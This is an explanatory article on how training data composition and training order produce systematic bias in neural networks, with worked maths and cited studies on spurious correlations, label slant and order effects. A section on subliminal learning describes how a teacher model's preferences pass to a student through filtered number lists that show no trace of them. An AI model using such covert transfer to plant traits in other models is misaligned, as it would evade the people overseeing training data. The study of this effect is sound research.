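# How training data and training order bias neural networks, and why the results are hard for people to check

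## Training, systematic bias and oversight: the basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from examples. Systematic bias is a regular tendency of the trained network to err or lean in one direction on some kind of input. Some of it comes from dataset composition, meaning which examples are used and in what proportions groups, topics, features and labels occur among them. Some comes from training order, the sequence in which the network receives the examples. Bias can arise without developers intending it. Most people who later use the network know neither its training data nor the order, but they still have to decide which of its answers to accept.

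### How training changes a network

A network's adjustable values are called its parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit passes its signal to the next. Language models have billions of parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with either 7 billion or 32 billion.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output was. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. That makes 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Moving each parameter the other way therefore lowers the loss, at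 least if the step is small. Gradient descent repeats this move many times, each time with the average gradient over a handful of examples, or batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\ell(z;\theta_t)$ for the loss on example $z$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The new parameters equal the old parameters minus the learning rate times the gradient.

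A model with a single parameter $w$, which predicts $y = wx$, illustrates this. If $w$ starts at 1 and the training example is $x = 2$, $y = 6$, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16 and the gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.8. Suppose the batch also contains a second example, $x = 1$, $y = 1$, which the model predicts exactly at the start. Its gradient is zero, so the average gradient is −8 and $w$ moves only to 1.4. The prediction for the first example improves less than it would have alone, and the prediction for the second is now slightly wrong. Real training involves compromises like this among vast numbers of examples.

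The composition of the data affects training through the average, because a kind of data that makes up 1% of the examples in the batches supplies about 1% of the terms, though some terms are larger than others. Order can also affect training, because the gradient depends on the current parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, since each weight's step depends on all the other weights and then alters the gradient for the next step. Adam, the basis of most current optimizers, also uses a weighted sum of the gradients from the current and past batches, and it scales the step separately for each parameter.

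Developers rarely keep the learning rate constant. A schedule raises it during a short warm-up and then lowers it for the rest of training. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) describe lowering the rate along a cosine curve to 10% of its maximum as the common choice, but found that lowering it linearly to zero worked consistently better. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports almost no difference in final loss between three schedules, but all three ended at a tenth of the peak rate, so the two results are compatible. Under the plain update rule, and with equal gradients, an example that arrives when the rate is a tenth of its peak moves the parameters a tenth as far as it would at the peak.

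An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Image classifiers commonly train for many epochs. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) note in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that large language models typically train for only one, because repeating old text is inefficient while new text is abundant. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of selected text. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million comes to roughly one and a half million updates. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. A training run is one complete training of one model, with its own starting parameters and order of data.

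### The stages of a language model's training, and what has an order

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge general collection of text. Olmo 3's collection had 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Mid-training continues the same task on a far smaller, more carefully selected set. Olmo 3's had 100 billion tokens, including a lot of maths, code, question answering and instructions. A short stage on long documents came next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that "mid-training" has no standard definition. Many developers call much the same thing annealing. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as combining better data with a falling learning rate.

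Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers requests. For Olmo 3, this had three parts. The model first imitated example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference tuning), and finally produced its own attempts and got a reward for good ones (reinforcement learning). Ettinger and colleagues report that training the larger model took about 47 days up to the end of the long-document stage, and post-training took about nine.

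Within a stage, developers normally shuffle the examples. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that random reshuffling is the preferred method in large codebases, and that it often reaches a good result faster than drawing examples with replacement. Shuffling also keeps the mixture of sources nearly constant from start to finish. Elgaar and Amiri compared a random shuffle with several sorted orders of the same fixed set of text samples. When they sorted by word frequency, the programming sites GitHub and StackExchange came mostly early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late. A shuffle is still one particular order, and another shuffle would give a somewhat different model. According to Mo and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, made use of this by repeating mid-training with different random orders and averaging the resulting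 models.

Between stages the order is deliberate. The small language model SmolLM2 is a clear case, because its developers published the proportions, which Mo and colleagues collect:

| Stage | Tokens | Web text | Code | Maths | Synthetic textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 trillion | 90% | 10% | – | – |
| 2 | 2 trillion | 75% | 20% | 5% | – |
| 3 | 2 trillion | 74% | 16% | 10% | – |
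| Annealing | 1 trillion | 58% | 24% | 14% | 4% |

More than half of the training was over before the first dedicated maths source came in. A planned order of training data like this is usually called a curriculum. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* for any control over when a model gets which data, and they stress that the order need not go from easy to hard.

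Practice varies more in post-training. The datasets are smaller, so developers can arrange individual examples. Xu and colleagues describe one method that runs the first epoch in random order and later epochs from easy to hard. In reinforcement learning, developers can't shuffle all the examples in advance, because they include the model's own attempts, which depend on its earlier training.

### The meanings of "bias"

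"Bias" has several meanings, and arguments about "biased AI" often switch between them. Emory and Grossman (2026) distinguish three in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*.

The main sense here is the statistical one, a tendency to err in one direction. For a kind of input $K$, a correct value $y$ and a model's output $\hat{y}$, it is the average signed error

$$\text{bias}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{y} - y \mid x \in K\right]$$

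Whether a model is biased depends on which inputs $K$ covers. A model that puts house prices 10% too high in one district and 10% too low in another may have no bias over the whole city but a large bias within each district. Signed errors make less sense when the output is a category or a text, but bias still means that the model regularly goes wrong in the same way on a given kind of input.

Bias can also mean unfair treatment of a group of people, which is the most pressing meaning for lawyers. Such treatment is a common form of statistical bias. Emory and Grossman go further and hold that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias, though not the reverse. That is right only if the correct answer is defined carefully. If a firm discriminated in hiring, a model that perfectly predicts its past decisions discriminates too, but has no statistical error measured against those decisions. The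 error appears only when the model's predictions are compared with who would have done the job well. A claim of systematic bias therefore always needs to state the standard against which error is measured.

Bias can also mean a preference that any learner must have. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, so a learner that favours no rule over another has no reason to expect 8 next. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point about learning programs in 1980. Emory and Grossman give autocorrect as an everyday example. Without a preference for common spellings, it would treat "teh" as no worse than "the". Every network therefore needs some bias in this sense, but its preferences can fit the task well or badly. A preference that works well on most inputs may be what causes the systematic errors on the rest.

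(Engineers also use "bias" for the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. This has nothing to do with the other meanings.)

### Scattered and systematic error

Suppose two programs each misread 50 of 1,000 hospital scans, an error rate of 5%. The first program's errors follow no pattern. The second program misreads every scan from the hospital's one portable machine and no others.

For a patient scanned on the portable machine, the first program's reading is right 95 times in 100, while the second program's is never right. The second program's overall error rate is also much less stable. If another hospital takes 30% of its scans on portable machines, the second program's error rate there rises to 30%, while the first program's stays at 5%. It therefore helps to speak of a model's reliability only for a stated kind of task, meaning how often its outputs are right on tasks of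 that kind.

A common safeguard against error is to ask a model again or to ask several models. If three programs like the first make errors independently of each other, their majority vote is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. Three programs that share the second one's fault all fail on every portable scan, so their majority vote is wrong in 5% of cases, the same rate as each program alone, even though their agreement looks reassuring. Simple spot checks do not distinguish the two programs either, because someone who looks at 20 random scans has about one chance in three of finding no error with either program.

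Systematic errors do have one advantage over scattered ones, because a person who knows the pattern can work around it. The hospital can send portable scans to a radiologist and trust the program with the rest. No such rule exists for scattered errors. Real models fall between these extremes. Since their errors are seldom fully independent, the 0.7% is a best case.

The same contrast holds for mistakes in the training data. According to Emory and Grossman, inaccuracies in large datasets tend to run in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas errors that lean one way, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, end up in the model. The update rule makes this plausible, because wrong labels that push a parameter up about as often as down barely change the average gradient, while wrong labels that all push it up shift the average. Correct labels can also mislead if an irrelevant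 feature happens to go with the right answer in the training data (a spurious correlation).

### What a user sees

The user of a chatbot or a diagnostic program supplies an input and gets an output, sometimes with an explanation. A chatbot generates its written explanation with the same parameters as its answer, so the explanation needs to be judged too. Generally, only the developer has access to the training data, their order, the checkpoints and any other training runs.

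Developers have not become more open about this lately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual score of large AI companies, reports that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclose least about training data and training compute. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Scores also vary a good deal between companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025) puts the best of the 13 at around 75 points and a middle group at around 35.

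Olmo 3 is at the open end of the scale, since anyone can download its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. But reading the pretraining text alone would take a person more than thirty thousand years at 250 words a minute, day and night. Stein and Raidl argue that even researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and source code face learning opacity, which means they do not understand how training brought the network to its final state, because they still cannot foresee from these materials how training will go. In their terms, prediction opacity is the separate problem of not knowing which patterns in the world a network has encoded.

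Oversight means that a person checks outputs and can correct or reject them. That person usually has only the outputs to work from, and often sees them one at a time. One wrong reading of a portable scan looks the same whether it is an isolated error or the fiftieth of its kind. People also tend to accept an automated output and discount the evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

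## How the make-up of a dataset becomes a bias in the model

A model's mistakes can be scattered or regular, depending largely on what its training examples have in common, including patterns the developers never meant to teach.

### Too few examples of a group or topic

Suppose that 95 in every 100 patients in a training set need 10 mg of a drug and the other five need 20 mg, but the model's input doesn't distinguish the two groups. The single prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, 10.5 mg. At that value, the 95 small overestimates balance the five large underestimates (95 × 0.5 = 5 × 9.5), so the average gradient is zero and training no longer changes the prediction. Most patients get half a milligram too much, and the rest get about half of what they need. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions, or a larger network, would still give 10.5 mg, because the model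 needs an input that distinguishes the groups to predict a different dose for each.

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can learn both doses, but it learns the small group's dose more slowly because the parameters that serve only that group get a gradient from just 5% of the examples. In the simplest case, the error on a group with share $p$ is multiplied by about $1-\eta p$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the small group needs about 19 times as many steps as the large one. Adam closes part of this gap by scaling each parameter's step separately.

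The number of examples also matters. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained image classifiers on four whole datasets and on a random tenth of each. One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds against land or water. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the groups of waterbirds against land and landbirds against water are small. The table gives the accuracy on the group that the classifier got wrong most often.

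| Dataset | Whole training set | Random tenth | Tenth with balanced groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds, training on a random tenth of the data instead of the whole set lowered accuracy on the worst group by 19 points, while average accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 96.7%. A developer who checked only the average would have thought the smaller set was nearly as good. The drop in the worst group shows that more data in the same proportions helps a small group, but better proportions can help more. A balanced tenth beat the whole set on three of the four datasets (the result for the digits varied a lot between runs).

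### A misleading feature that is usually right

The mismatched birds are hard to classify because there are few of them, and also because the background is associated with the wrong label. A model with two inputs is enough to work out the effect.

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The first input is a true feature, $b\,y$, which always matches the label and has strength $b$. The second is a misleading feature, $s\,m$, where $m$ is also +1 or −1 and equals $y$ with probability $a$. The model adds up the inputs with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and predicts the sign of the sum. Its loss is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-M})$, where the margin $M$ is $y$ times the sum and is positive when the prediction is right. With both weights at zero, each example pushes the weights along $\tfrac12 y$ times its inputs. The product $y\,m$ is +1 with probability $a$ and −1 otherwise, so it averages $2a-1$, and after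 one step

$$(w_1, w_2) \;\propto\; \big(b,\; s(2a-1)\big)$$

$$M_{\text{typical}} \propto b^2 + s^2(2a-1), \qquad M_{\text{exception}} \propto b^2 - s^2(2a-1)$$

With $b = 1$, $s = 2$ and $a = 0.95$, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.8, and the margins are 4.6 on typical examples and −2.6 on the exceptions. The model is right 95% of the time but wrong on every exception, although the true feature alone would classify every example correctly.

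The misleading feature can affect the output more than the true feature after the first training step even if it is much less than 95% reliable. At strength 2, this happens whenever $a$ is above 0.625. At strength 1, equal to the true feature's strength, it never happens, even if the misleading feature matches the label 99% of the time. Strength here means how far a feature moves the output for a given weight, so a background that fills most of a picture could easily be stronger than the shape of a beak.

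Fazla and Hashemi prove a similar result for very wide networks, under an approximation in which such networks train much like linear models. If $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, where $\alpha$ is the share of typical examples and the betas are the strengths of the misleading and the true feature, then for some initial period the expected loss falls on typical examples and rises on the exceptions. This agrees with the two-feature model if their strengths stand for the squares, $s^2$ and $b^2$, and the condition then reads 3.6 > 1. (A toy experiment in the same paper feeds the unsquared strengths into a linear model and tests the same formula. By the calculation above the boundary should lie in the squares there too, though the difference is small when $\alpha$ is close to 1.)

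The theorem covers only the start of training. Logistic loss produces very little gradient on examples that the model already gets confidently right, so as training continues, the typical examples contribute less and the exceptions come to dominate the gradient. In the two-feature model, with the whole dataset in every batch and a learning rate of 0.1, predictions on the exceptions get worse for about 40 steps, until the model gives their correct label a probability of only 24%. The predictions then improve, and after roughly 200 steps the model classifies the exceptions correctly. If training went on indefinitely, the misleading weight would become negligible relative to the true one.

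A real network has an easier option, which is to memorise the exceptions one by one. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) gave photos of small mammals random labels, and networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training photos while staying at chance on new ones. Once a network has memorised its few mismatched birds, their loss is near zero, so nothing pushes it further towards learning the shape of the bird. The Waterbirds classifier trained on the whole set learned about backgrounds before it learned about birds. Fazla and Hashemi cut the bird and the background out of the training pictures and tracked the network's response to each, and the response to the background settled much earlier.

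Text contains such features too. In a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, most of the pairs that share many words are labelled "implies". Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on this task and several others. When classifying whether two questions have the same meaning, BERT scored 90.2% on ordinary test pairs but 33.8% on pairs where the shortcut fails, which is worse than random guessing. On a set of posts labelled for abuse, it scored 81.3% on average and 35.6% on the minority group.

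Larger models did better on the question pairs but did not solve them. T5-3B, which has about 27 times as many parameters as the small BERT, reached 51.2%. It also differs from BERT in design and pretraining, so size may not explain all of the improvement. Within the GPT-2 family, going from the medium to the large model raised the score only from 44.9% to 47.5%.

### Why simple features come first

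Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Networks learn features that a simple function can compute, such as a patch of blue or a single word, before more complicated ones, even when the complicated feature predicts better. The two-feature model partly explains this, since a feature that moves the output strongly also gets a large gradient. But the model doesn't identify which features of a real dataset are strong. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave strength undefined and treat it as an unknown number. That makes the theory hard to test on new data, because the obvious way to find out which feature is stronger is to train a network and see which one it learns first.

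The evidence that networks agree about what is easy is firmer. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 networks of one design, ResNet-50, on the photo collection ImageNet. Each had its own random starting parameters and its own random batches. After every epoch they noted which photos each network classified correctly, and from this they computed a score for how early networks learn each photo. (This is the order in which networks come to get photos right. The order in which they saw the photos was random and differed from network to network.)

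The scores of two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older, much weaker AlexNet. At almost any moment of training, nearly all the networks got a given photo right or nearly all got it wrong. The stronger designs first learned what the weaker ones could learn, and then learned more.

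The shared learning order seems to require both neural networks and natural data. Hacohen and colleagues compared networks with AdaBoost, a method that adds up many very simple classifiers, and found a correlation of only 0.35 between their learning orders on the same photos, so the order doesn't seem to come from the photos alone. It also largely disappeared when networks were trained on artificial images of overlapping striped patterns or on the mammals with random labels. The paper leaves open what makes a particular photo easy.

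The networks also tended to give the same wrong answers, which is the important finding for systematic bias. A developer who retrains with a new random start, or has several networks vote, should therefore expect many of the same errors to return, as with the hospital whose three programs all misread the portable scans.

### Wrong and slanted labels

Random label errors largely cancel out. In the two-feature model, flipping a fraction $r$ of the labels at random multiplies both parts of the average gradient by $1-2r$. With one label in ten wrong, both weights are 80% of their former size, and every prediction stays the same. Noisy labels still slow learning, and a large network trained for many epochs can memorise them.

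Slanted labels do more harm. Suppose annotators mark 30% of the harmless comments in some dialect as abusive, but only 5% of other harmless comments. A model that can recognise the dialect lowers its loss by reproducing these rates. Such a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, and a harmless comment then starts at −0.85 if it is in the dialect and at −2.94 otherwise. A mildly suspicious word that adds 1 to this score raises the dialect comment's probability of being abusive to 54%, so it gets flagged, but raises the other comment's to only 13%. Very few harmless dialect comments might be flagged without such a word, which makes the slant easy to miss.

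More labels from the same annotators only let the model estimate their 30% more exactly, and a larger model reproduces their labels more closely. As with the firm whose past hiring was discriminatory, the error shows up only when the model is tested against a different standard, so other people must provide the test labels.

### Words, facts and things that occur together

For a language model, the next token serves as the label. Suppose some phrase about Australia's capital occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "Canberra" 80 times and by "Sydney" 20 times. If the model gives "Canberra" the probability $p$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss on these passages is

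$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency with which people wrote something, whether it was true or not.

A model can also get a fact wrong because it is rare in the training data. If the name of a small town's mayor occurs only twice, but thousands of passages show which surnames are common in that region, a model asked for the mayor is likely to produce a plausible local name instead. More text should help, because the mayor's name would appear more often, and so should a larger model, which has more room for details. Neither would correct the 80:20 split if the new text repeats it.

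Models also learn such associations between objects in pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for them in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They couldn't search the training data, which are too large and mostly closed, so they started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that a misleading feature could explain, such as an umbrella on a sunny day that leads the model to answer "rainy". For each remaining case, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature than without it. About a third of these cases involve objects that usually appear together.

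The best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9% on the original photos, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores overstate the problem because the photos were chosen for having fooled GPT-4o. The generated pictures are a fairer test for models that weren't used in the selection. On those with the misleading feature, OpenAI's o3 was right 50.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 37.4% of the time, compared with 78.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

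Larger models did not consistently score higher. On the original photos, the Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 11 billion, though the gap was only eight questions on a set of 124 photos. In the Qwen family, the larger model scored higher. A prompt that warned about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 42%.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on others, and its score rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its performance on ordinary questions dropped by about 14%, possibly because it had been using the same associations to answer them correctly. Pictures with umbrellas usually do show rain, so a model that relies less on umbrellas to identify rain will miss some questions it used to get right.

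### When a model amplifies an imbalance

Whether a model copies an imbalance in its data or enlarges it often depends on how a program turns the model's probabilities into answers. Suppose 70% of the cooks in a set of training photos are women, and a new photo is too blurred to show whether the cook is a man or a woman. A well-trained model gives "woman" a probability of 0.7. If the program picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities, it labels about 70% of the cooks in such photos "woman", as in the data. If it always picks the most probable answer, it labels all of them "woman", which enlarges the imbalance.

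Chatbots usually work somewhere in between. They draw each token at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probability stays at 0.7. At $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.84, with no change to the model's parameters. For a sharp photo the probability is already close to 0 or 1, so this amplification mostly affects inputs that contain little information about the answer.

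Training can also amplify an imbalance. In the two-feature model, the misleading feature agrees with the label in 95% of the data, but after the first training step it agrees with the prediction in 100%. The Waterbirds results show the same effect. In the worst group, the background never matches the true label, and because there are only two labels, every misclassified bird gets the label its background suggests. This happened to 19% of the group after training on the whole set and 38% after training on a random tenth. Average accuracy was 97% or 98%, so few birds on matching backgrounds can have been misclassified, and the predictions of these two classifiers therefore matched the background more often than the true labels did. After training on the balanced tenth, 7% of the worst group was misclassified.

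### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In every case so far, someone who knew what to look for could in principle find the cause in the data. That may not be possible when another model wrote the data, as with the synthetic textbooks in SmolLM2's last stage. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from text that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning.

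*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A "student" model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, trains on the remaining answers without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal afterwards, the student often names the owl.

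Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this between models with the same starting point. A simple version goes as follows. Let the student have parameters $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta+\delta$, with $\delta$ small. On any input their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ lists how the outputs change with each parameter. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\delta$, and

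$$\delta \cdot J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and learning to imitate the teacher on numbers can also change how the student responds about animals. The argument doesn't establish how large this effect is. It also applies to a teacher whose parameters have been altered, whereas the teacher in the owl experiment differs from the student only in the instruction it was given.

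In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how far the effect depends on a shared starting point by varying one thing at a time. They used small Pythia language models with 160 million parameters and fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. They then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

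| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student therefore do not strictly need to start from the same model, but when they did not, the effect in these models was mostly tiny. Some of the strongest transfers between different models also came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. However, when the student learned from the teacher's full list of token probabilities instead of its written numbers, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between identical ones.

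The method of fine-tuning also matters, though published results disagree. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 1 has 8,192 adjustable values, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed between models best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight.

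Feng and colleagues dispute this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the effect then grew steadily as the rank went down. After training on the numbers of a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With far more data, full fine-tuning passed the preference on too, and Tang and colleagues also got full fine-tuning to work in a small Pythia model. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to get. Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so their figures probably overstate how strong the effect usually is.

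Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference largely vanished if the standing instruction at the start of the conversation differed from the one in training. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instruction from training and 13% with no instruction, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea such as the superiority of AI over humans.

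Deleting every mention of a trait from model-written text may not stop a model trained on that text from acquiring the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced each number from a biased teacher model with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but at most 36% survived in the larger OLMo models. A human reader would not notice a slight bias in how often each number appears. However, the experimenters had deliberately given these teachers strong preferences, and the milder preferences of an ordinary model may leave much weaker traces.

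## Why the order of examples changes the model

Two networks that start from the same parameters and train on the same examples equally often can still turn out different if the examples come in a different order. This happens because each batch's gradient depends on how earlier batches have changed the parameters.

### Two batches in two orders

Take a network with parameters $\theta$ and two batches, A and B. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the average losses on the two batches, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$ at $\theta$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. A Hessian is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. For a model with one parameter, it is a single number, the curvature of the loss.

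A step on batch A moves the parameters to $\theta - \eta g_A$. At this new point the gradient for B is no longer $g_B$. If the step was small, it is about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. A step on B then subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient, which gives the result for A then B. Swapping the letters gives the result for B then A:

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A\, g_B$$

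The part with $\eta(g_A + g_B)$ is the same in both lines, so the two orders differ only by

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left( H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B \right)$$

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves the formula for losses that can be differentiated three times and whose curvature doesn't change abruptly. Many networks don't strictly meet these conditions because they contain units with a kink in their response, but in practice the formula is accurate for small steps. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, for learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap was between 0.99 and 1.00 times the predicted gap on every model tested.

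A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Let $L_A = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and $L_B = 2(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where $g_A = -1$, $g_B = 4$, $H_A = 1$ and $H_B = 4$, and uses $\eta = 0.1$.

If A comes first, $\theta$ moves to 0.1. This is further from B's lowest point, so B's gradient grows from 4 to 4.4, and the step on B takes $\theta$ to −0.34. If B comes first, $\theta$ moves to −0.4, A's gradient goes from −1 to −1.4, and the step on A takes $\theta$ to −0.26. The formula gives the same results: −0.3 − 0.04 and −0.3 + 0.04. Each order ends nearer to the last batch's lowest point than the other order does, because the first step makes the second batch's gradient larger in size.

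For any two bowl-shaped losses of this kind, with curvatures $h_A$ and $h_B$ and lowest points $a$ and $b$, the gap works out as

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\, h_A h_B\,(b - a)$$

The gap between the results of the two orders does not depend on the starting point. It always favours the later batch, and it grows with the distance between the points where each batch's loss is lowest. If those points are the same, the order makes no difference. Order therefore matters most between examples that push the model in conflicting directions, such as the typical and the mismatched Waterbirds pictures.

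Many optimizers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that this can create an order effect proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. If each step in the example adds 90% of the one before, A then B now ends at −0.25 and B then A at −0.62. The earlier batch now has the larger effect because its push has counted almost twice and the later one's only once. Further steps would also carry the later push forward, so most of this reversal is temporary.

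### From two batches to a whole run

An epoch has many more than two batches. For $N$ batches in the order 1, 2, …, $N$, the same expansion gives

$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

The last sum has one term for every pair of batches, containing the gradient of the earlier batch and the Hessian of the later one. An epoch of 1,070 batches has 571,915 such pairs. Reshuffling changes which batch in a pair comes first and which examples share a batch.

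Part of this sum is the same for every shuffle. Averaged over all possible orders, each pair contributes half of one term and half of the other. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the average shuffled run stays close to the path that infinitely small steps would take on a slightly different loss. This loss adds a penalty for large gradients on individual batches, and for small batches the penalty grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Random shuffling therefore gives every run a mild preference for parameters where the batches agree, along with an effect that depends on the particular shuffle.

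The expansion holds only while the parameters stay close to their starting values. Its errors build up over a long run, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* treats it as an open empirical question whether such a formula predicts anything about hundreds of steps. The one-parameter example can be analyzed over longer runs because its updates are simple enough to follow exactly.

Suppose training repeats the two batches for many epochs at $\eta = 0.1$. At the end of each epoch, $\theta$ settles at −0.74 if A always comes first and at −0.57 if B does. Neither order settles at −0.6, where the combined loss is lowest. With $\eta = 0.01$, the two values are −0.613 and −0.597. Making the learning rate ten times smaller shrinks the gap from one pair of steps a hundredfold, but training needs about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, so the final gap shrinks about tenfold.

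For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, the effect of order therefore fades if the learning rate shrinks towards zero and training continues until the parameters stop moving. At a constant learning rate, the two orders in the example give different results however long training continues.

The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so networks trained on the same examples in different orders may not end up with the same parameters, even if the steps shrink toward zero. For example, the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has low points at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. If different orders early in training leave one network at −0.04 and another at +0.04, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ brings them close to opposite low points in about 50 steps. Both then fit the training data equally well, but they can give different answers on inputs unlike the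 training data. Lowering the learning rate at that stage only brings each network closer to the low point it is already near.

In an older experiment that fits this account, Pascanu and Bengio (2013, *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*) trained networks on a stream of 32.7 million images of handwritten characters. They divided the first half of the stream into ten segments, replaced one segment at a time with fresh images, and retrained from scratch five times to see how much the finished network's outputs varied. They argue that the earliest examples have a relatively large influence because training must first settle on one low region of the error surface and afterwards only moves towards its bottom. They also note that a smaller learning rate reduces the variation, and that a rate of zero eliminates it. Because they replaced images instead of reordering them, the experiment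 measures the influence of examples at each position, not of order by itself.

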